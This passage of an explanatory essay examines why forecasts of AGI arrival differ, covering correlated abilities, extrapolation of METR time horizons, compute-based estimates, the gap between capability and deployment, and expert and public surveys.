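or about 6%. If one breakthrough would produce all four together, the chance is 50%. A forecaster who says "50% by 2035" and one who says "6% by 2035" could therefore agree about each ability and disagree only about how they are connected.

The effect on the median is large too. For four independent abilities to have a 50% chance of all arriving by a given date, each needs about an 84% chance, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. If the forecaster's median for each ability is 2035 but she doesn't reach 84% until 2050, her median for AGI is 2050, 15 years later.

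Real forecasts vary more across abilities. She might give language and logic a 95% chance each by 2035, vision 70% and movement 50%. The chance of all four is then about 32% if they are independent. It can't exceed 50% however closely they are linked, because this definition of AGI requires movement. Removing movement from the list would change the forecast date much more than removing language, which would hardly affect it.

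The evidence suggests that the arrival dates of different abilities are partly linked. Physical Intelligence built its household robot on a model that had already learned from web text and images, so progress in language and vision helped with movement. But Astra is excellent at mathematics and still misses visual details that most adults catch. People who expect AI to automate its own research have reason to expect the abilities to arrive closer together, because a very good automated researcher could work on robots and vision as soon as it existed. The choice of definition moves their forecast date less, since they expect all the dates to fall within a few years of the first big success.

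### Which trend to extend

Forecasters often date AGI by extending a trend, so the date depends on which trend they choose. One of the most influential is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-5 about three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that.

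METR would reserve the term AGI for AI whose work includes projects that last for months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Going from 16 hours to 512 takes five doublings:

16 → 32 → 64 → 128 → 256 → 512

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, but several readings from 2026 put the doubling time nearer four months. Starting in March 2026, five doublings take 20 months at the faster rate, ending in November 2027, and 35 months at the slower rate, ending in February 2029. The difference in rate moves the date by 15 months under the same definition.

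*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a date between these two, reporting that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days. Even a model with a 512-hour horizon would fail half of the three-month projects it attempted, and few employers would keep a person who failed that often.

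A bigger problem is that a trend in software may not predict progress in other skills. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied the method to other domains and found that models did about as well on mathematics and science questions as in software, but their horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. But that skill was improving about as quickly as performance on software tasks. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, although METR had limited data on driving.

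Suppose a skill starts 64 times, or six doublings, behind software. It would reach software's current level in two years at one doubling every four months, or in ten years at 0.6 doublings a year. Two forecasters can therefore agree that AGI needs robots and still give dates eight years apart, if one expects robots to improve as fast as software and the other expects them to improve only as fast as self-driving cars.

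Other forecasts are based on trends in computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing to match certain estimates based on the human brain. Her median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses using such models with newer figures for computing and the efficiency of AI programs gave dates around 2030. That 20-year difference comes mostly from the newer figures rather than a change in the definition of AGI.

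### Being able to do a job and doing it

Forecasts also differ over whether AI must only be able to do the work or must already be doing it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability arrives when some system can do the work, perhaps only inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when people use the system in ordinary products and workplaces. Transformation begins when it has a large, measurable effect on jobs, productivity or security.

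A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a new technology can take decades to change how businesses work. When American factories switched to electricity, the gains took two to four decades to appear in the sector's productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but that is weak evidence of how quickly AI will replace whole jobs. Anyone can open a website, while a hospital that wants to replace its billing department has to change its records, contracts and staff.

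Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea to the AI Impacts survey, but they mistakenly write that "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain why its date is so much later, but the survey's questions are about feasibility in both cases. Some researchers may have imagined adoption anyway, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works. If so, the gap comes from how they read the question rather than from the definition.

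In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) examined whether people disagree more about AI's abilities or about how those abilities will affect the economy. They surveyed US adults and employees of Anthropic, where the researchers work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups differed much more about what AI will be able to do. This suggests that, at least on jobs, they disagree more about capability than about adoption.

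### When people agree on the event

The same survey shows that people's forecasts can differ widely even when the definition is the same. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The discovery question is the more useful comparison because it was the same for everyone, while the work question depended on each respondent's job.

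The staff see new models early and use them all day, which should help them judge. They also work for a company that needs AI to keep improving, and people who doubt that it will are less likely to join. We can't tell from this which group is right.

Experts also disagree when there is little room for different definitions. One example is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as Navier–Stokes, by 2040, because a committee decides whether a solution is correct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results, as Sarma and colleagues report them, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. If OpenAI's proposed solution to Navier–Stokes is accepted, the optimists will have been right, and AI will have solved the problem more than a decade before 2040.

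A poll from October 2026 comes closest to asking researchers about AGI under a shared definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes how the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. They answered:

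| When AGI arrives | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It can't be built | 3.9% |

The remaining 30% gave other answers. The poll is small, and the report doesn't explain how Cybernews chose the researchers, so these percentages may not hold for the whole field. But they show that a written definition doesn't produce agreement. "A wide range" and "well-trained" leave room for interpretation, which probably explains some of the answers that AGI is already here.

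The poll also asked what it would take to build AGI. About 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. This question is closer to what forecasters actually disagree about. Karpathy expects AGI to take a decade because current models can't learn continually, don't use computers well enough, and have other gaps that he thinks researchers must close one at a time. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. Amodei expects current methods to get most of the way, and believes that models that can read a lot of background during a task may not need to learn as people do.

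Researchers who think AGI requires a breakthrough don't necessarily forecast a late date. In the poll, 66% of researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% said that a breakthrough was necessary. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% must have held both views, because the two shares add up to 118%. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

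### Does a learning requirement mean a later date?

Learning-based definitions of AGI may give later dates than economic ones, because an AI company can train a model to do bookkeeping, but human-like learning seems further off. Patel's forecasts are consistent with this, since he expects AI to be able to learn any office job four years after it can do taxes. However, these events also differ in scope, because doing taxes is a single task and the other event covers all white-collar work. A fairer comparison would be between AI that can do every office job after being trained for it and AI that can learn every office job from scratch.

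The other evidence mostly goes against the assumption. AI Impacts' latest survey produced dates 56 years apart, 2042 and 2098, from two definitions that are both about work and don't mention learning. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, yet in August 2025 he cut his forecast from ten years to about five, which puts AGI around 2030. That is earlier than Karpathy's forecast and about 20 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's, both of which are based on definitions about work.

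Scores on a test of learning can also rise faster than forecasters expect. On ARC-AGI-3, the best result with the standard harness went from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year. Anyone who took the low scores of March 2026 as a sign that efficient learning was decades away would have had to reconsider by September. The games cover only a small part of what people learn, so the jump doesn't mean that AGI under the full learning-based definition is equally close. But after such a jump, "models can't learn new things" is a poor reason for a late date unless the forecaster specifies which things, and how long the models must remember them.

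Either definition could be met first. A quick learner could be AGI by the learning-based definition before anyone had taught it accounting, but it wouldn't meet the economic definition until it had been trained to do most jobs. A system that could do most current jobs after years of expensive practice, but was still slow to learn a new one, would meet the economic definition first. If Patel is right that most whole jobs require learning at work, the two dates may be close together.

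The range of skills a system must learn probably affects the forecast date more than the requirement to learn does. Someone who asks only for quick learning at a computer might reasonably give a date near Chollet's. If she also wants the system to learn carpentry, hairdressing and football as a person does, it would need a robot with good hands, so her date would depend on the trend for robots. An economic definition that included those jobs would also give a later date.
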